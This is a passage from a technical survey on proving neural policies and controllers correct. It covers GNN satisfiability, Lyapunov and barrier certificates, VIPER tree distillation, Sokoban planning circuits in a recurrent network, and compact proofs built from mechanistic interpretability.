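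This argument fails if the nodes can carry arbitrary fractions as labels. *Degree-Bounded Satisfiability of Local MPNNs with Sum Aggregation is NEXPTIME-hard* (Sälzer, 2026) proves that satisfiability for truncated networks is then NEXPTIME-hard even if no node has more than three neighbours. The digits of a single fraction can store a computer's entire memory. In the proof, each node of a tree stores the start and end of a stretch of computation, and its two children do the same for the two halves of that stretch. A tree 20 levels deep can represent about a million steps, while the network checks only that neighbouring nodes fit together. Sälzer credits the idea for the proof to the AI model GPT-6 Astra.

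The same problem needs only polynomial memory when nodes have yes-or-no properties. Objects in the planning domains discussed here have such properties, so the harder result doesn't apply to them. However, many domains don't limit how many neighbours an object can have. In Logistics, for example, a truck may carry any number of packages.

### The same question for C2

An algorithm can always decide whether some finite structure satisfies a given C2 formula. For GNNs, satisfiability can be undecidable, even though standard GNNs can make only the distinctions that C2 can make. This is because a single GNN can express a condition that would take infinitely many C2 formulas. For example, C2 can express "two red neighbours and two green ones", but it needs a separate formula for each number and has no single formula for "equally many red and green neighbours". A GNN can test this by subtracting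 one count from the other.

Rules avoid part of this difficulty because their conditions only test whether a feature is zero or positive. If the features are definable in C2, an algorithm can decide whether some structure satisfies a rule's condition. But the number of blocks above A is not definable in C2, and the effect "n decreases" compares two counts that may be arbitrarily large.

These results all concern a single output or condition, but a policy acts repeatedly, and each move changes its next input. A network that gives every state the same V permits every move. The earlier proof that no algorithm can decide whether a policy solves an infinite class therefore applies to neural policies too, even when every question about a single output of the network is decidable.

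### Proving that a controller works forever

A controller for a machine may have to run indefinitely, so checking a fixed number of steps isn't enough. Engineers instead look for a Lyapunov function, which assigns a number V to each state. According to *Hyperlyve* (2026), V must be zero at the target state, be positive at every other state, and decrease along every run.

For example, suppose a machine should stay at position 0 on a line. Without control, its distance from 0 doubles at every step. A neural controller adds a push u, so the next position is 2x + u, and the network computes

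u = −1.5 · ReLU(x) + 1.5 · ReLU(x − 2) + 1.5 · ReLU(−x) − 1.5 · ReLU(−x − 2).

Let V be the distance from 0 in metres. Up to 2 metres, the push towards 0 is 1.5 times the distance, so each step halves V. Between 2 and 3 metres, the push is 3, and V becomes 2V − 3, which is less than V. At exactly 3 metres the machine stays where it is, and beyond that it moves away from 0, for instance from 4 to 5 to 7 metres. So from any start less than 3 metres away, the machine gets closer to 0 at every step and eventually gets arbitrarily close to it.

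The proof covers unlimited time, although it examines only one step and needs only one copy of the network. Its conclusion is weaker than in planning, where V falls by at least 1 at each step and the run must reach a goal. This machine may keep halving its distance to the target without ever reaching it.

For more complicated machines, researchers often can't find a suitable V by hand, so they train a second network to compute it. Training penalises violations of the three conditions but doesn't rule them out, so a verifier still has to check the whole region. *Hyperlyve* describes a method that splits the state space into pieces on which V is linear and checks the pieces in parallel, using the exact equations of motion. *Bridging Control with Neural Network Verifier alpha-beta-CROWN* (2026) is a tutorial on using one of the leading one-step verifiers for control problems.

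The conditions are hardest to verify close to the target, where V barely falls. In the example, V falls by only 0.0005 at 0.001 metres from the target, so a solver with a tolerance of 0.001 can't confirm the decrease. According to *Region of Attraction Estimate Learning and Verification for Nonlinear Systems* (2025), methods with such a tolerance prove convergence only outside a small neighbourhood of the target. The paper presents a method that verifies the conditions for every state in the region.

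*Learning neural controllers for nonlinear systems from data* (2026) reports a proof for a neural controller that keeps an iron ball floating at a chosen height. The system has three state variables. The solver dReal confirmed the Lyapunov conditions throughout a specified region, and a separate analysis of the linearised system showed stability near the target. The Lyapunov function also decreased in some states outside the certified region, so the controller may work from more starting states than the proof covers.

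V may fall even as the machine leaves the verified region, and nobody has checked what happens outside it. *Learning and Verifying Stabilizing Controllers with Structured Neural Control Lyapunov Functions* (2026) gives a way to rule this out. The method first finds a set that contains every state the machine can reach in one step from the verified region. It then finds the lowest V among the states in this set that lie outside the region, and certifies only starting states with a lower V than that. V can only fall from such a state, so the machine never leaves the region.

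### Checking a network against a safety envelope

To prove only that a controller avoids failure, one can use a barrier function, which defines a boundary between the starting states and the failure states that no run crosses. For the rover in the previous section, this function can be the surplus fuel x − y, where x is the fuel in the tank and y is the amount needed to return. The surplus is at least 0 at the start and negative in every failure state.

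The proof is simpler if it leaves out the network at first. Suppose a rule allows the rover to drill only if x is greater than y. Drilling uses one unit of fuel, so x is still at least y afterwards, and resting changes nothing. Any controller that obeys this rule is therefore safe forever. Such a rule is called a control envelope, because the controller may do anything within its limits.

The last step is to check that the network obeys the rule. Since y starts at 2 or less and never changes, the rule forbids drilling only when x and y are both 0, both 1 or both 2. The network drills only when x is at least 3, so it never drills in those states. The earlier proof covered tanks that hold up to five units, but this one covers tanks of any size, because the envelope allows either action whenever there is spare fuel.

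Differential dynamic logic extends this approach to machines that move continuously. Its formulas describe both the controller's decisions and the differential equations for the motion between them. Engineers can prove an envelope safe for unlimited time in KeYmaera X, a proof assistant for this logic, even if the equations have no exact solution formula. Teuber, Mitsch and Platzer connect such proofs to neural networks in *Provably Safe Neural Network Controllers via Differential Dynamic Logic* (2024). Their method, VerSAILLE, turns a proven envelope into a specification that ordinary network verifiers can check. The guarantee for unlimited time then holds for any network that meets the specification, as *Vancomycert* (2026), a case study of a drug delivery system, explains. Teuber and colleagues demonstrated the method on aircraft collision avoidance.

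Julian and Kochenderfer (2019) used a different method for the same kind of task in *Guaranteeing Safety for Neural Network-Based Aircraft Collision Avoidance Systems*. They calculated which advice the networks could give in each situation, and from this every way an encounter between aircraft could end. They proved that networks giving either horizontal or vertical advice were safe if the aircraft's movements stayed within certain limits. When they relaxed the limits, some encounters became potentially unsafe. Proofs in differential dynamic logic likewise depend on their equations of motion.

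Engineers can also use a certificate while the machine is running. A separate program checks each action the network proposes and changes or rejects any that would break the safety condition. This can make even an unverified network safe, but not necessarily useful. If the rover's network always proposed drilling, the program would block it once the surplus reached zero, and the rover would make no further progress. Marzari and colleagues also point out that verification is still needed, because a learned certificate must itself be proved correct.

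### From a few towers to every tower

The controllers above have a fixed list of state variables, while the GNN satisfiability results cover every size but only one output. A proof that a neural policy solves a class of planning instances has to cover every instance size and the policy's whole run. One way is to show that every move in every instance lowers the network's score V by at least 1.

The restriction that makes single outputs decidable can make this condition impossible to meet. If V has only 100 possible values and falls with every move, no run can have more than 99 moves, but clearing a block with 51 others above it takes 101. So no network whose final output has finitely many values can meet the condition for all towers. Ending the network with an unlimited sum over all objects avoids the problem, because the sum can keep growing even if each object contributes one of finitely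 many numbers.

In a very simple domain, a network of this form allows a complete proof. One such domain is Blocksworld without a gripper, where one action moves a clear block and the goal is to have every block on the table. Suppose the network takes as input only which block is on which, has 30 local layers, and computes V as the sum of one number per block. A block's number then depends only on how many blocks are above and below it, and any count of 30 or more has the same effect.

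A tower of 61 blocks has one more block in the middle than a tower of 60, with at least 30 blocks on either side of it. Every further block adds another of these middle blocks, which all contribute the same number to V. Moving the top block to the table therefore changes V by the same amount for every tower of 61 or more blocks. If a program confirms that this move lowers V by at least 1 for towers of 2 to 61 blocks, the result holds for all taller towers.

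These 60 calculations, with allowance for rounding, would prove the policy correct for any number of blocks. Every state that isn't a goal has a tower with a top block, so the policy always has a move that lowers V by at least 1. V can't keep falling forever, because an instance has finitely many states. The proof doesn't require anyone to understand the weights, and it works whether or not the units are truncated. However, as with the rules for clearing a block, someone has to supply the fact that blocks never form a circle.

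The proof relies on each block having few neighbours and on all blocks being interchangeable. If the table counts as an object, it connects all the towers and can have any number of neighbours. If the goal specifies where each block belongs, there are far too many different neighbourhoods within 30 steps to list. In Logistics, where a truck can carry any number of packages, there may be infinitely many neighbourhoods.

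## Extracting a readable policy from a neural network

The only complete proof about a neural policy in the last section relied on the domain being extremely simple. Another approach is distillation. Networks are comparatively easy to train, so researchers train one, copy its behaviour into a decision tree or a short program, and then verify and use the copy.

### How VIPER turns a network into a tree

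Bastani, Pu and Solar-Lezama (2018), in *Verifiable Reinforcement Learning via Policy Extraction*, introduced a distillation algorithm called VIPER. It needs a trained network and an estimate of each action's value, which is the total reward the network would collect if it continued playing after that action. VIPER works in these steps:

1. The network plays several games, and the program records each state along with the action the network chose.
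2. The program draws a sample from these records. States where a mistake would be costly are more likely to be in the sample.
3. A standard algorithm fits a decision tree to the sample.
4. The tree plays several games. For each state it visits, the program asks which action the network would have chosen and adds the answer to the records.
5. The program repeats steps 2 to 4 and keeps the tree that performs best.

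Step 4 is necessary because the tree copies the network imperfectly. Its mistakes lead to states that the network would never have reached, so the network's own games contain no examples of what to do there.

The weight in step 2 is the difference in value between the best and worst actions in a state. In Spanner, for example, states where the man could walk past a spanner he needs get a high weight. Once he is at the gate with enough spanners, he can tighten the nuts in any order, so the choice of nut adds nothing to the weight.

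Counting how often a tree disagrees with the network would be a misleading way to judge the tree, as a simplified version of an example from the paper shows. A robot starts in the middle of a corridor. A side door near the left end leads to a prize of 30 points, and the right end has a prize of 29.5. The network sends the robot left and through the door. A tree that always sends the robot left disagrees with the network only at the door but wins nothing, while a tree that always sends it right disagrees almost everywhere but wins 29.5 points.

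Weighting also makes the trees smaller. To play Pong perfectly, VIPER needed a tree with 769 nodes, while the same procedure without weights needed 7,967. VIPER's trees are still larger than necessary for their performance, according to *Optimal Decision Tree Policies for Markov Decision Processes* (2023).

### What Bastani and colleagues proved

The most complete proof is for a toy version of Pong in which a wall replaces the opponent. The policy moves a paddle along the bottom of the screen and loses if the ball gets past it. The network has 600 neurons, according to a poster by Bastani and colleagues. VIPER distilled it into a tree with 31 nodes, and both the network and the tree played perfectly in tests.

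Bastani and colleagues proved that the tree never loses by showing that whenever the ball starts in the top half of the screen, it returns there within 40 steps. The same argument applies from the new position, so the proof covers unlimited time. The solver Z3 can check the claim because the ball's motion and the tree's decisions are both linear within each of a finite number of cases.

Z3 found a counterexample. When the ball starts near the edge of the screen, the paddle may move back and forth and miss it. Bastani and colleagues found that they could fix this by either adding a test at the top of the tree or making the paddle slightly longer. With either change, Z3 proved in under five seconds that the policy never loses.

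The other results are more limited:

| Task | Nodes in the tree | What the proof covers |
|---|---|---|
| Balancing a pole on a cart that moves right | 3 | The pole stays up for 10 steps, in a linear approximation of the physics |
| Balancing a pole on a cart that stays in place | 3 | The system returns to its target from a small region around it, in a polynomial approximation |
| Atari Pong | 769 | Small changes to the inputs don't change the action in five sampled states |

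In the second task, the tree learned from a conventional control algorithm, because neither the original network nor a tree distilled from that network was stable. Bastani and colleagues had no model of Atari Pong, so they couldn't prove anything about winning.

Checking the tree took under three seconds for each of the five Pong states. Reluplex, an early network verifier, took between 12 and 649 seconds on four of the states and timed out after an hour on the fifth. But Reluplex checked a separately trained network, and the two checks used different software, so the times don't isolate the effect of using a tree instead of a network.

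Larger tasks may need trees too big for anyone to read. For a simulated running robot called half-cheetah, the tree had 9,757 nodes and earned slightly less reward than the network.

### The guarantee belongs to the tree

The toy Pong proof covers the tree but not the network it was distilled from. Bastani and colleagues report that the network did not make the mistake that Z3 found in the tree, so distillation had introduced the error. They also say they could not tell whether the network made other mistakes. After repairing the tree, they could prove that it never loses, but for the network they had only a perfect test record.

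A copy can also be safer than the network it imitates. In the earlier experiments with formula neural networks, one copy was provably safe although the original network was not.

A guarantee proved for the tree would also hold for the network if the network chose the same action as the tree in every state the tree can reach, because the two policies would then produce identical runs. But proving this means checking the network's output over all those states, which is the kind of problem distillation was meant to avoid. People who want the guarantee therefore have to use the tree itself.

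The same problem arises when people use a readable copy only to explain a network. Ladner and Althoff (2026) studied this in language models in *The Misery of Mechanistic Interpretability*. Researchers often interpret these models by training a simpler network to imitate part of the model, then reading off the simpler network's active features. In one example, replacing a word with a synonym changed the topic of the leading features from growing a pathogen to workplace culture.

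Ladner and Althoff used a verifier to calculate an upper limit on how far the copy can differ from the part of the model it imitates, for all inputs in a region around a sentence. Training the copy to make this limit small reduced it by about 90 per cent in one layer of the language model GPT-2. Even then, they could prove for only two or three of the 20 leading features that the feature would stay among the leading ones when synonyms replaced words in the sentence. They attribute this partly to GPT-2 itself, whose predictions also change when the wording does.

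### Programs as policies

A program can express some strategies more briefly than a tree because it can combine several measurements in one formula. In *Programmatically Interpretable Reinforcement Learning* (2018), Verma, Murali and colleagues trained a network to drive a simulated racing car and then searched for a program that behaved similarly. The programs drove more smoothly than the networks and adapted more easily to new environments. But Bastani and colleagues say that networks outperform programs of this kind even at balancing a pole.

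Later work has tried to make the copies easier to use. *Interpretable and Editable Programmatic Tree Policies for Reinforcement Learning* (2024) presents a method that distils networks into tree-shaped programs that people can edit, and reports that the programs match the networks' performance. *Interpretable reinforcement learning with decision-tree pruning* (2026) describes ways to prune distilled trees so that they are easier to read.

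A readable program can still be hard to understand. *Scheduling That Speaks* (2026) presents programs that decide which rule to use for ordering jobs. One of them gives priority to the job with the most work remaining if

1.00 + 0.79·LD − 0.84·AM + 1.20·AO − 0.84·JD − 1.84·ST > 0.

Here AO measures how many operations are available and ST measures how much their durations vary. Anyone who knows the five quantities can calculate the result, and the signs show which way each one shifts the decision. But the formula doesn't show why the weight on ST should be 1.84 or whether the schedule will be good.

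Rules can also help test the network they came from. *Testing and Improving RL Policies via Rule Learning* (Lopez-Miguel, 2026) describes a system called LEGIBLE that extracts rules from a neural policy and uses domain knowledge to generalise them. It then forces the policy to follow the generalised rules. If performance improves, the network had failed to learn the general rule, and the rule shows where the network is weak. This method can reveal faults in the network, but it can't prove there are none.

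### Can people follow these policies?

Few studies have tested whether people understand readable policies better than networks. *Interpretable reinforcement learning with decision-tree pruning* states that human studies have consistently found decision trees more interpretable than neural policies. But one of the two works it cites for this is a position paper about classifiers, which make single decisions rather than sequences of them.

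Kohler, Delfosse and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating Interpretable Reinforcement Learning by Distilling Policies into Programs*, cite user studies from 2010 and 2011 that found trees easier to understand than models based on equations. Because such studies are expensive, they instead rewrote each policy as a plain Python program with every operation spelled out and measured the program. They used the time it took to compute one action as a proxy for the effort of working out an action by hand, and the amount of text it contained as a proxy for the effort of reading the whole policy.

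One study compared about 40,000 distilled policies, including trees, linear formulas and small neural networks. Trees took less computing time because choosing an action requires following only one path through the tree, but a network could be a shorter program than a tree with a similar number of parameters. The best compromise between simplicity and performance varied by task. It was a network for landing a spacecraft and a tree for Pong. For Seaquest, a video game with 180 state variables, none of the distilled policies reached the required score.

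One of their examples shows what these measures leave out. It is a policy for the hill-climbing car mentioned earlier. With position p and speed v, the policy computes three scores and takes the action with the highest:

- push left: 0.969p − 30.830v + 0.575
- don't push: −0.205p + 22.592v − 0.63
- push right: −0.763p + 8.237v + 0.054

If the car is at rest at p = −0.5, the scores are about 0.09, −0.53 and 0.44, so the policy pushes right. Anyone can do this calculation, but it doesn't show whether the car will reach the top, which depends on how the actions and the physics interact over many steps.

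In *ReShap* (2026), fifty participants saw states from the video game Ms. Pac-Man together with a decision tree, and had to work out which action the tree would choose. The researchers recorded their accuracy, response times and trust in the tree. The study tests whether people can follow a tree, but it can't show that trees are easier to follow than networks or programs, because participants saw neither of those. They also predicted single actions, in only four trials each. A study of whether people can check a policy would have to ask them to find faults, such as the one Z3 found in toy Pong.

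### How hard it is to answer "why this output?"

Another way to compare policies is by how much computation it takes to explain an output. Barceló, Monet and colleagues studied this for models with yes-or-no inputs and a yes-or-no output in *Model Interpretability through the Lens of Computational Complexity* (2020).

Suppose a robot has three inputs: whether an obstacle is near, whether the robot is moving fast, and whether the floor is wet. Its decision tree makes it stop if an obstacle is near, or if it is moving fast on a wet floor. When an obstacle is near, that alone explains why the robot stops, because the other inputs can't change the output. Barceló and colleagues call a set of input values that guarantees the output in this way a sufficient reason.

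A sufficient reason is a set of input values that guarantees a policy's output. A program can check one in a decision tree by fixing those inputs, removing the branches that no longer apply, and testing whether all the remaining leaves give the same output. In a multilayer network, the program may have to test every combination of the other inputs, and 40 binary inputs have about a trillion combinations.

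The table shows how hard four such questions are in the worst case. "Fast" means the time grows only polynomially with the size of the model. A single-layer network adds up its weighted inputs and compares the sum with a threshold.

| Question | Decision tree | Single-layer network | Multilayer network |
|---|---|---|---|
| What is the smallest change to the inputs that would change the output? | Fast | Fast | NP-complete |
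| Is this set of inputs a sufficient reason? | Fast | Fast | coNP-complete |
| What is the smallest sufficient reason? | NP-complete | Fast | Σ₂ᵖ-complete |
| If we fix some inputs, how many combinations of the others give "yes"? | Fast | #P-complete | #P-complete |

Researchers believe that none of the problems with named classes has a fast algorithm, and that Σ₂ᵖ-complete problems are harder than NP-complete ones. All four questions are therefore easier to answer for trees than for multilayer networks. But finding the shortest explanation is hard even for a tree. That question is easier for a single-layer network than for a tree, while the last question is harder.

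These results measure difficulty relative to the size of the model, but a tree may have to be much larger than a network that computes the same function. For example, a tree that determines whether an odd number of its 20 inputs are true needs 2^20 leaves, about a million, because every path has to test all 20 inputs. A ReLU network can do this with a single hidden layer of 20 units. So a question about a tree may take a long time to answer even if that time is short relative to the tree's size.

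Barceló and colleagues also acknowledge that their results concern only worst cases and explanations of single outputs, and they don't claim to measure what people find understandable. *Local vs. Global Interpretability* (2024) extends this kind of analysis to questions about a model's overall behaviour. *Hard to Explain* (2024) considers only realistic inputs, and finds that when a multilayer network is involved, the network largely determines how hard the question is.

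Explaining one output is easier than explaining the whole policy. For example, the condition of the pick-up rule explains why the policy for clearing block A permits a particular pick-up, but not why the policy eventually clears A.

### Inside a network that plays Sokoban

Researchers can also try to work out how a network makes its decisions instead of copying it. One of the most detailed attempts involves a recurrent network that plays Sokoban, a puzzle in which the player pushes boxes onto targets. The network learned by trial and error, with no built-in planning procedure.

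Taufeeque, Quirke and colleagues (2024), in *Planning in a recurrent neural network that plays Sokoban*, found that the network's internal activity predicts its actions about 50 steps ahead. At the start of a level, the network sometimes moves in circles, which gives it more time to compute a plan. *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning* (2025) also reports that such a network forms plans and that changing them changes its actions.

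These studies showed that the network had plans, but not how it made them. *Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels* (Taufeeque, Tucker and colleagues, 2025) investigates how it does so. The network's memory has 96 channels, each holding one number for every square of the grid. In 59 of them, called path channels, a strong value on a square means that a box or the player will move in a certain direction from there. For example, a strong value in a "box right" channel means that the network plans to push a box on that square to the right.

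The network builds a plan as follows:

1. It marks possible first moves next to the boxes and possible last moves next to the targets.
2. It extends these paths square by square, forwards from the boxes and backwards from the targets.
3. Where a path runs into a wall, the network puts negative values. These spread back along the path and erase it, which allows another path to develop.
4. If several paths compete for the same box, the strongest suppresses the others.

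Taufeeque and colleagues tested this account by erasing parts of the network's memory. Erasing what the 59 path channels had stored from earlier moves reduced the share of levels solved by 57.6 per cent. Erasing the other 37 channels reduced it by 10.5 per cent, while erasing 37 randomly chosen path channels reduced it by 41.3 per cent.

Another experiment tested whether changing particular channels would make the network take a different action. This worked in 86.3 per cent of cases for channels about boxes, but only 53.2 per cent for channels about the player. The paper attributes the lower figure to the fact that the player channels only affect the action when the player isn't pushing a box. For the channels that hold just the next action, the success rate was about 99 per cent.

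The account also implies that the network picks whichever path connects first, and usually chooses short paths only because they take less time to build. To test this, Taufeeque and colleagues gave the network two partly built paths, 13 and 7 squares long, each with two squares missing. The network chose the longer path, as the account predicted.

They could also explain a failure on large levels. The network was trained on 10-by-10 grids, and its values fade along longer paths. In one family of zigzag levels, it failed on grids larger than 15 by 15. Multiplying the weights that update its memory by 1.2 let it solve levels up to 25 by 25. Larger factors sometimes left the plan stuck in a loop, so this doesn't make the policy work at every size.

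Much of the network remains unexplained. Taufeeque and colleagues found no clear meaning for 21 of the 96 channels. They can't explain when the network switches from one box to another, or why moving the player by one square sometimes changes the plan. Four other networks they trained separately had similar mechanisms, but all had the same architecture.

This account supports predictions about the network, but it doesn't prove that the policy avoids dead ends. It describes what the channels usually do, and a proof would have to cover every level, including those where the unexplained parts affect the decision.

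### Using an explanation to shorten a proof

In *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability*, Gross, Agrawal and colleagues (2024) turned explanations of networks into proofs. They trained 151 small transformers to read four numbers between 0 and 63 and return the largest. A computer can measure a model's accuracy exactly by trying all of the roughly 16.8 million possible inputs. Gross and colleagues wanted to prove a lower limit on the accuracy with much less computation.

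The researchers first worked out how the models find the largest number. Raising a number by one multiplies its attention weight by about 3.4, so the largest number usually gets most of the attention. Each model then copies the number it attends to, and the order of the numbers hardly matters.

Part of this explanation makes it possible to skip checking most inputs. In the input 5, 60, 12, 7, the largest number is 60, and the last number, 7, has a special role because the model produces its answer at that position. The other two numbers, 5 and 12, can affect the answer only through a weighted average. If neither could cause an error by itself, a mixture of the two can't either, so it is enough to check inputs with at most three different numbers.

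Gross and colleagues shortened the proof further by using more of the explanation. For example, attention depends mainly on the size of a number, so they could replace a large matrix of attention values with a simple approximation and calculate a limit on the error. The table shows four of their 102 proof strategies.

| Strategy | Approximate number of calculations | Average guaranteed accuracy |
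|---|---|---|
| Try every input | 140 trillion | 99.92% |
| Check inputs with at most three different numbers | 34 million | 95.31% |
| Avoid checking every combination of three numbers | 2 million | 70.2% |
| Also approximate two parts of the model | 2 million | 61.0% |

The second strategy needs about four million times fewer calculations than the first and loses less than five percentage points. The later strategies lose much more because the explanation is incomplete. A proof that replaces part of the model with an approximation must allow for the worst effect the remaining errors could have. Proofs of the same length gave better guarantees for models that matched the simple explanation more closely.

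These worst-case assumptions are the main obstacle to using the method on larger networks. Suppose a calculation passes through four stages, each with a small error. In practice, the errors may largely cancel, but a proof can't rely on this unless someone can show why. When Gross and colleagues approximated several stages separately, their upper bound on the total error was orders of magnitude larger than the actual error, which made the guarantee useless.

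Correctness in planning also requires more than these proofs establish. An accuracy of 99.92 per cent leaves about 13,000 wrong answers among the 16.8 million inputs, and a single wrong answer from a policy could lead to a dead end. Each proof covers only inputs of one fixed length.

Researchers have since applied the method to other small networks. In *Towards a unified and verified understanding of group-operation networks* (2024), the networks learned to combine elements of a mathematical group, such as two ways of reordering five objects. For a substantial fraction of these networks, the guaranteed accuracy was close to the true accuracy. *Modular addition without black-boxes* (2024) studies networks that add numbers and start again from zero on reaching a fixed number, as a clock does. It explains one part of such a network as approximating an integral, to try to prove limits on its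 behaviour without running it on every input.

The method was hard to scale because people had to write a separate proof for each model and task. *Interactions Between Crosscoder Features* (2026) shows how a program could in principle build the proof from a crosscoder, a tool that breaks down the activity of several layers into a shared set of features. On a 33-million-parameter language model that writes simple stories, this gave meaningful limits for individual layers of one type, but the errors for the whole model were too large for the proof to guarantee anything.
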